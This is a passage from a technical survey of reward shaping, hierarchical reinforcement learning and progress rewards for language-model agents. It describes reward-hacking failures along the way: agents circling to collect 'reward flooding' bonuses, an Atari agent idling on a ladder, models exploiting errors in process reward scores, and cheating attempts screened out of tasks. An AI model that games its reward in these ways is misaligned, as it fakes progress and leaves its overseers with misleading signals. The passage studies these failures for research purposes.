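Potentials that change during training can cause the same mismatch. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews which guarantees survive when the extra reward changes as the agent learns. The review groups methods by what they do to the task's own reward:

- They may add to it, as shaping does.
- They may replace it with a learned or generated reward.
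- They may redistribute it over time, or recalculate it for a different goal.
- They may leave it alone and influence learning in some other way, for example through the choice of training tasks.

The shaping theorems apply directly only to methods that add to the reward, and other methods need their own proofs. Even an added reward must have the right form, with a state's potential on arrival matching its potential on the next departure, as Devlin and Kudenko required. A potential that depends on the current step of a plan is fixed throughout training if the plan step counts as part of the state, so the original theorem covers it.

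Devlin and Kudenko assume in their proof that the potential changes as the agent moves through the environment. But many deep learning agents keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which they learn repeatedly and in random order. Suppose the buffer holds a step into s1 recorded when Φ(s1) was 4, and a step back to s0 recorded when Φ(s1) was 1. When the learner combines the two, looping appears to gain 0.7, even if no actual loop ever gained that much. Müller and Kudenko avoid this by recalculating the whole buffer whenever they update the potential.

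Recalculating stored rewards can also make earlier experience useful. In the simplified errand, the agent obtains its potential only after the first episode, when its estimate for starting is −2. A greedy agent won't start again, so a potential applied only to future steps would not change that estimate. If the agent recalculates the reward for the stored step from s0, the reward becomes −2 + 0.9 × 8.33 = 5.5, and the agent tries the errand again.

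The critic is still out of date after the rewards are recalculated. A shaped value is V(s) − Φ(s), so when Φ(s1) falls from 4 to 1, the correct shaped value of s1 rises from 4.1 to 7.1, although the task is the same. With a table, the designer can add 3 to each estimate for s1. A neural network has to learn the change through further training, and meanwhile it bootstraps from values based on the old potential. Bahrpeyma notes that existing theory covers little of how changing rewards interact with neural networks, bootstrapping and replay. The proofs concern the best policy and don't establish how quickly a potential can change before the learner becomes unstable.

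### Rewards written by language models

A language model can also write the reward function as a short program. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines such programs in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where an agent may have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the rewards from a description of each task. The rewards did not have to take the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so they were not guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

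The most damaging of the common faults was "reward flooding", in which small rewards for routine actions outweigh the reward for success. One program gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, an agent that constantly walked forward could collect a discounted total of almost 0.02/0.01 = 2, while MiniGrid gives at most 1 for success. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. Other programs contained errors about the environment, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. Rewards too small to have any effect were rarer. Giving a bonus only once per episode prevents the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but Wang and colleagues point out that the bonus can still change which course of action is best.

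They treat the faults as bugs to diagnose. After a trial run of 500 episodes, a program checks for warning signs, such as a high shaped reward with few successes. The language model receives the results, any warnings and a list of common faults, and then revises its code, up to three times. The table gives average success rates over ten runs.

| Task | No shaping | First version | Revised version | Written by people |
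|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revision helped greatly on the tasks with keys and doors. On LavaGap and FourRooms, even the revised rewards did worse than no shaping.

The list of common faults might have produced the gains on its own, so they don't show that the diagnosis worked. When Wang and colleagues removed the list and the warnings, leaving only the numerical results, success on KeyCorridor fell from 86.7% to 11.5%. With the list but no warnings, it was 70.7%, and the difference from 86.7% could be due to chance. In a stricter test, they gave the model the list and a full description of the environment from the start. They tried three language models on two tasks, and revision produced no statistically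 reliable improvement in any of the six comparisons after correction for multiple tests.

The warnings could also do harm. Simulated running tasks have no definition of success, so their success rate was always zero. The program therefore reported reward hacking after every trial, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward.

A designer could rule out reward flooding by asking the language model for a potential and using ordinary code to calculate the differences. Müller and Kudenko describe an earlier system that built potentials from a language model's knowledge, but it needed a hand-written translation of every state and action into text.

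### When a learned reward is really a value

Learning a reward from human choices can go wrong even if people choose sensibly. In the standard method, people compare two short recordings of behaviour, and the learner fits rewards that give the preferred recording a higher total. Suppose one recording shows the agent starting the errand, for a reward of −2, and the other shows it refusing, for 0. A sensible person prefers the first because it leads to the payment. The method attributes this choice to the recorded steps alone, so the learned reward treats reaching s1 as rewarding in itself.

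*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a strong version of this, assuming that people judge a recording by its rewards plus the value of its last state. If people compare pairs of single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the standard method learns V∗ plus a constant. With longer recordings, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

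Using V as a potential would have been safe. To see what goes wrong when it becomes a reward, suppose a designer adds γV(s′) at each step of the errand without subtracting V(s). The three arrivals, discounted to the start, add

- 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 at s1
- 0.9 × (0.9 × 9) = 7.29 at s2
- 0.81 × (0.9 × 10) = 7.29 at s3

The actual payment is also worth 7.29 at the start. The agent therefore counts the same payment four times, which raises its return from 5.29 to −2 + 4 × 7.29 = 27.16. If the employer paid only 2.5, the errand would be worth −0.18 and the agent should refuse, but counting the payment four times makes the errand appear to be worth 5.29.

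The problem gets worse if the agent can wait in s3. Each step of waiting earns 0.9 × 10 = 9, so waiting forever is worth 90. Collecting the payment ends the episode with only 10, so the agent never collects it. With V as a potential, each step of waiting would earn 9 − 10 = −1.

Marklund and colleagues show that a small amount of this confusion can be enough. Their example has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0 and the agent waits for an opportunity, which comes with a small probability at each step and takes it to an intermediate state. There the reward is -1, and the agent can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward and returns it to the common state. They judge policies by average reward per step, without discounting.

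Suppose the wait lasts 100 steps on average and reaching the goal gives a reward of 20. An agent that always moves on receives 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose also that a learned reward gives +1 for the intermediate state instead of −1. Under the learned reward, moving on gives about 0.21 per step and staying put gives 1. An agent that maximizes the learned reward therefore stays in the intermediate state forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

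Marklund and colleagues define the degree of confusion as β in a learned reward of (1 − β)r + βV∗, where r is the true reward. In this example, any β above about 0.06 makes the agent stay put. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, the same failure occurs if the goal's reward is large enough and the opportunity to reach it is rare enough. The risk arises when the agent can't often return to the most rewarding states but can easily stay in a state that is valuable only because of where it leads.

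The proof covers only this small example, but a similar failure has occurred in practice. Borja Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from human judgments. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high as the agent climbed, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues do not propose a method for separating reward from value, and they doubt that perfect separation is possible. One alternative is to learn the advantage, which subtracts the value of the current state. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues (2024) noted that using the exact optimal advantage as the reward preserves the best policy, just as the ideal potential does. But their agents performed poorly in several episodic tasks when they used a learned approximation.

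## Intermediate goals and hierarchical reinforcement learning

The Atari agent that stayed on the ladder treated an intermediate goal as its final goal. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, one part of the agent is designed to do this. A lower policy learns to reach a subgoal, such as the top of the ladder, and an upper policy chooses the next subgoal.

A subgoal can supply a potential for reward shaping, which leaves the agent's best policy unchanged. Alternatively, it can supply a pseudo-reward, which is used only to train the lower-level policy and makes that policy pursue the subgoal whether or not it serves the agent's real goal.

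### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave multi-step behaviours their standard form in reinforcement learning. They call such a behaviour an option, and it has three parts:

- an initiation set, which contains the states where the agent may begin the option
- a policy, which chooses the actions while the option runs
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state

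In one example, a robot can begin the option of opening a door only where there is a door. The option's policy has the robot reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops once the door is open. A single action counts as an option that always stops after one step, so the agent can choose between actions and longer behaviours by the same method.

The value equation over options resembles the Bellman equation:

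V(s) = maxₒ [r(s, o) + Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, o)V(s′)]

Here r(s, o) is the discounted reward the agent expects while option o runs, and p(s′ | s, o) is the probability that the option stops in s′, multiplied by γ for each step it takes to get there.

Suppose the agent has an option that starts the errand and runs until s3. With γ = 0.9, the option's expected reward is −2 and its discounted probability of stopping in s3 is 0.9³ = 0.729. If V(s3) = 10, the option is worth −2 + 7.29 = 5.29. The agent finds this value in one calculation, without first working out the values of s2 and s1.

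Options save more decisions when the reward is further away. If each option lasts ten steps, a reward 100 steps away is only ten decisions away. With a learning rate of 1, one-step TD learning needs 100 episodes to propagate the reward back to the first decision, while a learner that updates only when an option ends needs ten. Options also shrink the search. With four actions there are about 10⁶⁰ sequences of 100 steps, but with four options there are only about a million sequences of ten options. The smaller search helps only if at least one of those million sequences leads to the reward.

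Options don't shorten the delay itself, because γ still applies to every step. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value whether the agent makes 100 decisions or ten.

An agent that can choose only among options may be unable to follow the best policy. Letting it choose single actions as well avoids this, but gives it more choices to evaluate at each decision. Sutton, Precup and Singh also show that an agent can do better than its plan by interrupting an option when another choice becomes more valuable.

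### How two levels learn together

A designer can write the options by hand, but many systems learn both levels. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992), Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton described managers that set tasks for lower-level learners. The lower learners earn a reward for completing the task they received, even if the environment gives none. HIRO, which Ofir Nachum and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies the idea to simulated robots:

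1. Every ten steps, the upper policy sets a subgoal in the form of a desired change in the robot's state, such as a move to a new position.
2. The lower policy chooses each action, given the current state and the subgoal.
3. After each action, the lower policy receives a pseudo-reward equal to minus the distance that remains to the desired state.
4. After ten steps, the upper policy receives the sum of the task's own rewards over that period and learns from the whole period as if it were one action.

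Both levels can use ordinary TD learning. The lower policy gets feedback at every step, even if the task's reward is hundreds of steps away. The upper policy's return excludes the pseudo-reward, so training doesn't reward it merely for reaching subgoals.

The upper policy's experience becomes outdated as the lower policy improves. On the errand, the upper policy might set the subgoal of an approved claim while the lower policy still tends to throw the form away. The record then shows that this subgoal led to a loss of 2, although the same subgoal would later lead to the payment. HIRO therefore replaces the subgoals in old records with those most likely to make the current lower policy take the recorded actions.

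### What a lower policy ignores

A lower policy rewarded only for arriving has no incentive to avoid losses on the way. Suppose the agent in s1 can reach s3 in one step by paying a fee of 7 for express handling, or in two steps by free ordinary handling. The table compares these two routes under three ways of using s3 as a subgoal, with γ = 0.9.

| What the agent receives | Ordinary handling | Express handling |
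|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-reward of 1 for arriving, and nothing else | 0.9 | 1 |
| Task's rewards, with a potential of 10 at s3 | 8.1 | 2 |
| Task's rewards until s3, then a stopping value of 12 | 10.8 | 5 |

With the pseudo-reward alone, the lower policy pays for express handling because it arrives one step sooner. The upper policy's return includes the fee, so choosing this subgoal in s0 has a value of −2 − 0.9 × 7 + 0.81 × 10 = −0.2. This value is accurate because the lower policy would pay the fee. The upper policy therefore doesn't choose the errand, even though it would be worth 5.29 without express handling.

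The potential leaves the comparison as it was without shaping, so the agent takes the ordinary route.

The upper policy could avoid the fee by setting s2, which lies on the ordinary route, as the subgoal. In general, closely spaced subgoals let it avoid losses but require more decisions, which reduces the benefit of having two levels.

An advantage of pseudo-rewards is that a lower policy trained to reach a place can still reach it after the task's rewards change, and the upper policy can use that lower policy for other tasks. A potential gives the agent no incentive to learn to reach places off the best route.

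### Keeping the task's reward in the subtask

The third row of the table follows *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022). In a reward-respecting subtask, the agent receives the original task's rewards until it stops, and then a stopping value that depends on the state where it stops.

The stopping value can't simply be the estimated value of that state, or the subtask would duplicate the main task. Sutton, Machado and colleagues therefore add a bonus for a chosen feature of the state. Their value estimate is a weighted sum of features, and the stopping value for feature i is

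zⁱ(s) = v̂(s) + (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ)xᵢ(s)

Here v̂(s) is the estimated value of the state, xᵢ(s) is the strength of the feature, wᵢ is its current weight and w̄ᵢ is one of the highest weights it has had. The option stops when the stopping value is at least as high as the value of continuing. The bonus prepares the agent for times when the feature is more valuable than it is now.

The test environment is a grid with two rooms joined by a hallway. Reaching the goal gives +1, and each step into a region between the start and the hallway gives −1. With γ = 0.99, the best route goes around the region and has a value of 0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.843. The reward-respecting option for reaching the hallway also goes around the region, while an option that takes the shortest path goes straight through it.

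They then gave each option to a planner that repeatedly applied the value equation. The planner eventually found the best policy in every case. With the reward-respecting option, it needed far fewer calculations than with single actions alone. The shortest-path option made planning slower than using no option. Each extra option adds a calculation to every update, and the shortest-path option was seldom part of a good route.

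The size of the bonus matters. At a weight of 1 for the hallway, the option avoids the losses, but at 100 it takes the shortest path. A weight of 10 gave something in between and still sped up planning. The express fee shows why. The table uses a bonus of 2 on top of the true value of 10, but a bonus above 60 would make the fee worth paying to arrive one step sooner. (The calculation adds the stopping value to the last reward without a further discount, as Sutton, Machado and colleagues do.)

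A larger test used four rooms, where a move went in the intended direction two-thirds of the time. The planner improved fastest with reward-respecting options for the four hallways. Shortest-path options came second, and eigenoptions, which follow the layout of the environment and ignore the task's reward, came third. With single actions alone, the planner improved more slowly at first but finished slightly ahead of where it did with any set of options, although errors in the estimated values may explain this difference.

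Planning was slowest with options from option-critic, which also learns from the task's own reward. Option-critic learned its options only in the states it usually visited, so they were poor elsewhere, and it rarely produced four distinct and useful ones. Keeping the task's reward is therefore not enough to make an option useful. All these tests used small grids with one table entry per state, so they don't show how well the method works with neural networks.

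### Planning over subgoals

The agent can also use subgoals to calculate a potential. Lo, Roice and colleagues (2024), in *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models*, do this in four steps:

1. For each subgoal g and nearby state s, the agent learns two numbers. One is r(s, g), the discounted reward it can expect on the way from s to g. The other is Γ(s, g), the probability of getting there, discounted for the time it takes.
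2. It plans over the subgoals alone, by repeatedly setting ṽ(g) to the maximum of r̃(g, g′) + Γ̃(g, g′)ṽ(g′) over the subgoals g′ that it can reach from g. The tildes mark quantities that refer to subgoals.
3. It gives each ordinary state the potential Φ(s), the maximum of r(s, g) + Γ(s, g)ṽ(g) over nearby subgoals.
4. It learns the real task with the extra reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

On the errand with s3 as the only subgoal, the agent gives s1 a potential of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and s0 a potential of −2 + 7.29 = 5.29. Both are exact because s3 is on the best route. If no subgoal is on that route, the potential will be wrong, but the agent can still learn to ignore the detour.

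Lo and colleagues tested the method in a four-room grid and in PinBall, where the agent steers a ball with momentum around obstacles. They also used a version of PinBall without momentum. In all three, the learner reached a good policy much sooner with shaping than without it. A potential based on straight-line distance also helped in PinBall, but less, and random potentials slowed learning.

Another learner used the potential in place of its own estimate of the next state's value. It learned much more slowly or settled on a worse policy, because errors in the subgoal values then affected its goal directly.

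The researchers supplied the subgoals and trained the local models in advance, so the learning curves don't include that work. The models needed only moderate accuracy, and errors of up to 20% in some places did no serious harm. Training the models with two passes through the data led to a suboptimal policy, but four passes were enough for a good one.

With deep Q-learning, the method at first converged to a suboptimal policy in PinBall. The extra rewards were sometimes ten times larger than the task's reward. Multiplying them by 0.1 solved the problem. Limiting them to between −1 and 1 also worked, but the theorem's guarantee does not hold with that change.

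The method's guarantee has another gap, because the method adds no extra reward when either of two successive states has no subgoal nearby. An agent could therefore enter an area with subgoals nearby where the potential is 1, leave it where the potential is 4, and gain about 3 in extra reward on each loop. Lo and colleagues don't report this behaviour, but the cancellation in the shaping theorem no longer rules it out.

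In another experiment, a lava pool appeared on the shorter of two routes after the agent had learned to take it. Agents adapted fastest with subgoals on both routes or only on the alternative one. Before the lava appeared, however, having subgoals only on the alternative route led a new learner to settle on it, even though it was slightly longer. The theorem guarantees that the shorter route remains optimal, but the learner didn't explore enough to discover this.

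A subgoal can also be an instruction that carries no reward of its own. *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control* (Jewett and Saisubramanian, 2025) uses a simplified model of the task supplied by a person, such as a grid laid over a continuous space. A planner finds the shortest path through the model and tells a single learned controller which cell comes next. The controller receives the task's reward plus a shaping reward whose potential is the negative of the remaining path length. The planner's instruction depends only on the state and the task, so the best policy remains available to the controller.

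They compared this method with one that used the shaping without subgoals and another that took subgoals from the same planner. Their method learned fastest on navigation and object-moving tasks when it used the grid model. With a coarser model that treated each room as one area, it could still learn a task with a key and a locked door. The coarser model worked poorly in a maze and a lava course, which were each a single room, because the potential then gave almost no sign of progress.

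### A robot's progress through a list of subtasks

In robotics, a written instruction often supplies the subgoals. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AtomicRL*, split an instruction such as clearing a table into K subtasks in a fixed order. A small network watches the robot and judges how far it has got with the current subtask, on a scale of B levels. The potential combines the two:

Φ = (z − 1 + c/B)/K

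Here z is the number of the current subtask and c is the progress level, from 0 to B − 1. A robot halfway through the third of five subtasks has a potential of (2 + 0.5)/5 = 0.5. If it drops the object and its progress level falls, it receives a negative extra reward.

Zhang and colleagues store each potential they calculate and subtract the same number at the next step, so the extra rewards cancel even if the network's estimates change. But they give no extra reward on the last step of an episode, which, as Grześ showed, leaves part of the potential uncancelled. A robot that runs out of time on the fifth subtask therefore keeps more extra reward than one that fails on the first, which amounts to partial credit. Zhang and colleagues reduce the weight of the shaping during training, which also reduces this effect.

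They fine-tuned robot models that take images and instructions as input, and compared their method with PPO, a standard way of training a policy from estimated advantages. On LIBERO-LONG, a set of ten simulated tasks, the success rate rose from 95.4% to 99.0% with one model and from 94.8% to 98.8% with another. On three tasks with a real robot, it rose from 61.3% to 69.3%, or six more successes in 75 trials.

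Most of the improvement came from a different change. If the robot completes three subtasks and fails the fourth, ordinary advantage estimation passes the failure's negative TD errors back to the earlier actions, although those actions succeeded. Zhang and colleagues multiply such errors by 0.3 when they cross from a failed subtask into the one before it. Starting from a weaker model, they added one component at a time:

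| Training method | Success on LIBERO-LONG |
|---|---|
| PPO with a reward for final success | 78.2% |
| With weaker blame across subtasks | 87.8% |
| With shaping that fades during training | 89.6% |
| With more practice and exploration on weak subtasks | 91.2% |

If this test used the usual 50 trials per task, each figure comes from about 500 trials, so chance could account for the last two gains. Chance could also account for the differences between using a potential and giving a plain reward for each completed subtask. The potential was ahead by 1.6 percentage points under PPO and behind by 0.4 with the weaker blame.

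Reducing the blame that a completed subtask receives for later failures is also risky, because an action in that subtask may have caused them. For example, a robot may complete one subtask by putting a box where it blocks the next one. The critic can still learn that this position is bad, but the later failure has less direct influence on the action that put the box there.

### Finding subgoals

An agent without a list of subtasks has to find its own subgoals. A common choice is a bottleneck, a state that links two well-connected regions, such as a doorway between rooms. Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto (2001) looked for states that occur often in successful attempts but not in failed ones. Other methods map which states the agent can reach from each state, then look for narrow connections or for landmarks spread across the map.

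A bottleneck is useful because many routes pass through it, but an agent cannot tell from the bottleneck's location how much reward it will lose on the way there. In the two-room experiment, the reward-respecting and shortest-path options had the same hallway as their subgoal, but only the reward-respecting option sped up planning.

Sutton, Machado and colleagues reduce finding subgoals to choosing features. A feature is a good candidate if its contribution to value is sometimes high and sometimes low, because the agent can then learn in advance how to reach it. They don't address where the features should come from.

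Systems that work from images can learn a compact description of states and choose goals within it. Director, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2022, has an upper policy that picks a goal from the internal states of a learned world model. The lower policy receives a pseudo-reward for bringing the current state closer to that goal.

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) looked for subgoals inside networks trained only to predict what comes next. The networks learned from recordings of agents visiting coloured locations in a set order. The agents either moved through a grid world or controlled a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings didn't include rewards or labels for the location an agent was heading for.

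In the grid world, a linear classifier could nevertheless identify the current subgoal from the network's internal activations, and it became more accurate as the agent moved. To test whether these activations affected behaviour, the researchers trained a small matrix for each subgoal and used it to modify the activations halfway through the network. When they applied a subgoal's matrix, the network produced the actions for reaching that subgoal. By switching matrices in the right order, they could make the network complete sequences of subgoals that were longer than those in training, and in new orders, with a high success rate.

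At this stage Kobayashi and colleagues still used subgoal labels, but they then trained a second network, the metacontroller, to generate the matrices without them. During training, the metacontroller sees the whole recording, including later steps, and learns to keep one matrix for many steps before switching. In what they call internal RL, an upper policy chooses among these learned behaviours and receives the task's sparse reward. They report that internal RL learned tasks where ordinary fine-tuning failed, and that it outperformed an earlier hierarchical method.

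The lower level of this system learns by imitation and needs no pseudo-reward, so how it handles losses on the way to a subgoal depends on how the recorded agents handled them. The experiment also used tasks built from subgoals and recordings of agents that pursued those subgoals, so it doesn't show that useful subgoals will emerge from less structured data.

### How much hierarchy itself contributes

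Theoretical results on hierarchy are mixed. Lo and colleagues review proofs that options can make planning converge faster and reduce the experience an agent needs. Other results show that adding options doesn't always make a problem easier to solve, and that finding the best options for planning can be computationally hard.

When a hierarchical agent learns faster, the two levels may not be the reason. In the errand, if an option runs from s0 until the payment, its first run returns 5.29, and a greedy agent starts the errand again. A learner without options gets the same result from a four-step return.

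Ofir Nachum and colleagues (2019) tested such explanations in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, using simulated movement, navigation and pushing tasks. They attributed most of the benefit to better exploration. An agent that keeps one subgoal for several steps tends to travel far enough to find something new, while random single actions often cancel out. Agents without a hierarchy became competitive when they used multi-step returns and explored with similar persistence, for example by following one of several policies for a while before switching.

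Park and colleagues trained their agents on fixed recordings, so exploration can't explain their results. In their method SHARSA, an upper policy proposes several subgoals and selects the one with the highest estimated value, and a lower policy imitates the recorded actions that lead to it. Multi-step returns alone account for about two thirds of SHARSA's gain over one-step targets on the 20-button puzzle, and a little over a third on the 24-button puzzle. On the eight-cube task, where SHARSA had some success, multi-step returns alone brought no improvement. SHARSA also trains its policies differently from the other methods, so some of its advantage may come from this difference rather than from the subgoals.

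## Progress rewards for language-model agents on long tasks

A language-model agent acts by writing text that includes commands, such as opening a file, clicking a link or running a test. A program carries out each command, and the agent reads the result before writing the next one. Fixing a bug in a large program may take hundreds of these steps, and the agent usually gets no reward until the tests pass or fail at the end. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training changes the probability of each token, so a single pass or fail may have to provide the feedback for tens of thousands of tokens.

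Designers often set the discount factor γ to 1 for these tasks, so a late reward keeps its full value. The difficulty is working out which of the many earlier choices led to that reward.

### Comparing whole attempts

The common training method does not try to work this out. Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in 2024, in *DeepSeekMath*. Its basic form works as follows:

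1. The model makes G separate attempts at the same task.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward Rᵢ, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. Each attempt gets the advantage Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group).
4. Training makes every token of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If two of eight attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58.

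GRPO is a Monte Carlo method that uses the group's mean reward to estimate the value of the starting state, s0, and has no value estimate for any other state. If an agent runs the errand as far as s3 and then throws the form away, GRPO penalizes every action equally, including the decision to start, whereas training with an accurate critic would penalize only the last action. These errors average out over many attempts because useful steps appear more often in successes, but longer tasks require more attempts.

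GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, because all the advantages are then zero. In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculate how often this happens. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all G attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight attempts, that is 66% at p = 0.05 and 92% at p = 0.01. Some training programs discard such groups and try other tasks, which wastes little computation when failures are rare but most of it when tasks are hard.

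### Why critics disappeared and how they came back

Before GRPO, the standard method for training language models with reinforcement learning was PPO, which uses a learned critic. Shao and colleagues dropped the critic for two reasons. It is usually another network about as large as the model, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train a critic to be accurate at every token when only the last token earns a reward.

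In *VAPO* (2025), Yu Yue and colleagues at ByteDance returned to using a critic and changed how it was trained. With the usual λ of 0.95 in advantage estimation, a TD error 100 tokens later counts for only 0.6% of its size, so in a long answer the final reward has little effect on the estimates for early tokens unless the critic is already good. They trained the critic on complete returns before using it, and raised λ towards 1 for longer answers. A model with 32 billion parameters then scored 60.4 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 50 for DAPO, a critic-free method using the same base model. The model answered each problem in a single response, without issuing commands or receiving results along the way.

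In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in an agent that navigates websites. When they estimated advantages from one-step TD errors alone, the agent's success rate first fell from about 31% to about 25%, because the critic was still inaccurate, and later rose to more than 37%. Mixing the observed return into the advantage estimates prevented the early drop.

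A critic can improve credit assignment for individual steps, but it can't help with a task the agent never completes. Hu and colleagues point out that a critic trained on nearly identical returns gives advantages close to zero everywhere. Such tasks need another source of information about progress.

### Rewarding steps of reasoning

Process reward models, one source of progress rewards, score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark the steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong, and trained a model to predict the marks. The *DeepSeek-R1* report (2025) describes trying such models and giving them up because steps are hard to define in general reasoning, their correctness is hard to judge, and the model being trained can easily exploit errors in the scores.

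A step can also be correct but useless, like restating the problem. In *Rewarding Progress* (2024), Amrith Setlur and colleagues proposed rewarding a step for how much it raises the chance of success. They estimate that chance by having a separate policy, the prover, finish the solution many times. If the prover succeeds 30% of the time before the step and 50% after it, the step earns 0.2. The prover can't be too strong or too weak, because if it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, every step earns about zero. They report that reinforcement learning with this reward was five to six times more sample-efficient and more than 6% more accurate than with a reward model that scores only outcomes.

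With exact estimates, this reward is potential-based. Adding a line of text has no random outcome, so the reward equals Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the prover's chance of success. At the end, Φ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the designer gives the step rewards a weight of α and keeps the final potential, an attempt earns

R + α(R − Φ(s₀)) = (1 + α)R − αΦ(s₀)

The final reward grows by a constant factor and the rest of the total is the same for every attempt, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. But all failed attempts still have the same total, so the reward doesn't distinguish between failures if GRPO scores each attempt as a whole.

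### Milestones for web agents

Wang and colleagues use subgoals to measure progress in their training method, MiRA:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro splits each task into subgoals, such as opening the to-do page and then opening the first item.
2. A checker notes when each subgoal was complete in attempts that succeeded.
3. Each step gets a progress label between 0 and 1, which rises in a straight line from one completed subgoal to the next.
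4. A "potential critic" learns to predict the label from the current page and the actions so far.
5. During training, each step earns the task's reward plus α[P(s′) − P(s)], where P is the predicted progress.

If an attempt completes the first two of three subgoals at steps 2 and 4 and ends at step 9, the label is 0.5 at step 3 and about 0.87 at step 7. A separate value critic learns to predict the chance of final success.

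The subgoals are a fair but imperfect guide to success. In a validation set, 79% of the attempts that completed every subgoal succeeded, and only 60% of the successful attempts completed them all.

The benchmark was WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks on sites such as a shop, a map and a code-hosting service. Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, succeeded about 31% of the time after imitating recorded examples. MiRA raised this to 43.0%. Without the potential critic, training levelled off at about 35%, so the progress reward accounts for roughly 8 of the 12 points gained, and those 8 points are about 13 tasks. The paper's summary gives a rise from 6.4% to 43.0%, which also includes the gain from imitation.

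MiRA's progress reward has the form of potential-based shaping but not its guarantee, and Wang and colleagues call it a practical variant. They argue that it doesn't bias the agent away from the real task, because the value critic learns only from final success. But this separation removes a safeguard. With true potential-based shaping, a critic trained on the shaped rewards would learn to subtract the potential, leaving the advantages unchanged. MiRA's critic isn't trained on the progress rewards, so they stay in the advantages. If two clicks are equally likely to lead to success but one reaches a page with predicted progress 0.5 higher, the one-step advantage estimate is 0.5α higher for that click, however long training lasts. The reward also keeps the potential of the last page, so a failure that looks nearly complete gets more reward than one that doesn't.

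The subgoals also help without any training. When Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a checklist of them and reviewed it at each step, its success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training with MiRA helps little when an agent can't reach even the first subgoal.

### Partial credit by design

Hu and colleagues deliberately give up the guarantee. Programs generate their tasks by first building a correct result, such as a clean database of a shop's sales, and then producing the messy files from which the agent must rebuild it. Because the program has the correct answer for every stage, it can score the agent's work after each command without a language model as judge.

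The score Φ is a weighted sum of the scores for each part of the task and runs from 0 to 1. No part can score higher than a part it depends on, so a correct total calculated from a wrong table earns nothing. If the agent overwrites good work, Φ falls. Before a task enters the training set, 14 attempts at cheating must all score zero.

Each step earns λ times the change in Φ, with λ = 0.25. The changes add up over the attempt, and Φ starts at zero, so the total reward is

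R = (1 if the work passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ(final state)

The shaping theorem requires a final potential of zero. Hu and colleagues keep the second term because setting the final potential to zero would remove it and give all failed attempts the same reward again. In a test of 24 groups of eight attempts to rebuild a database, every attempt scored zero on the final check, but Φ varied within every group. In one group, an agent had rebuilt the whole database but never submitted it.

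The remaining guarantee applies only to single attempts. A pass earns 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25, so no amount of partial progress can earn more than finishing. The guarantee doesn't extend to agents that succeed only some of the time. Suppose one agent passes 20% of the time and gets 90% of the way when it fails, while another passes 30% of the time and makes no progress when it fails. Their average rewards are 0.43 and 0.375, so training favors the agent that succeeds less often. Hu and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible only if the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points, which rules out very little for agents that rarely succeed.

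The study compared several rewards by training a 9-billion-parameter model and testing it on 18 computing and mathematics tasks from Agents' Last Exam, with five attempts at each task. The mean score includes partial credit, and computation is measured in processor-hours per training step.

| Reward in training | Mean score | Tasks solved in at least one attempt | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 1 | – |
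| Final result only | 0.25 | 1 | 16.7 |
| Final result plus Φ itself at every step | 0.29 | 1 | 9.7 |
| Final result plus the change in Φ | 0.29 | 2 | 9.0 |

The progress signal clearly reduced computation, probably because fewer groups had to be discarded, and it raised the partial-credit score. The evidence that it helped agents finish more tasks is much weaker, since the best and worst rewards differ by only one finished task.

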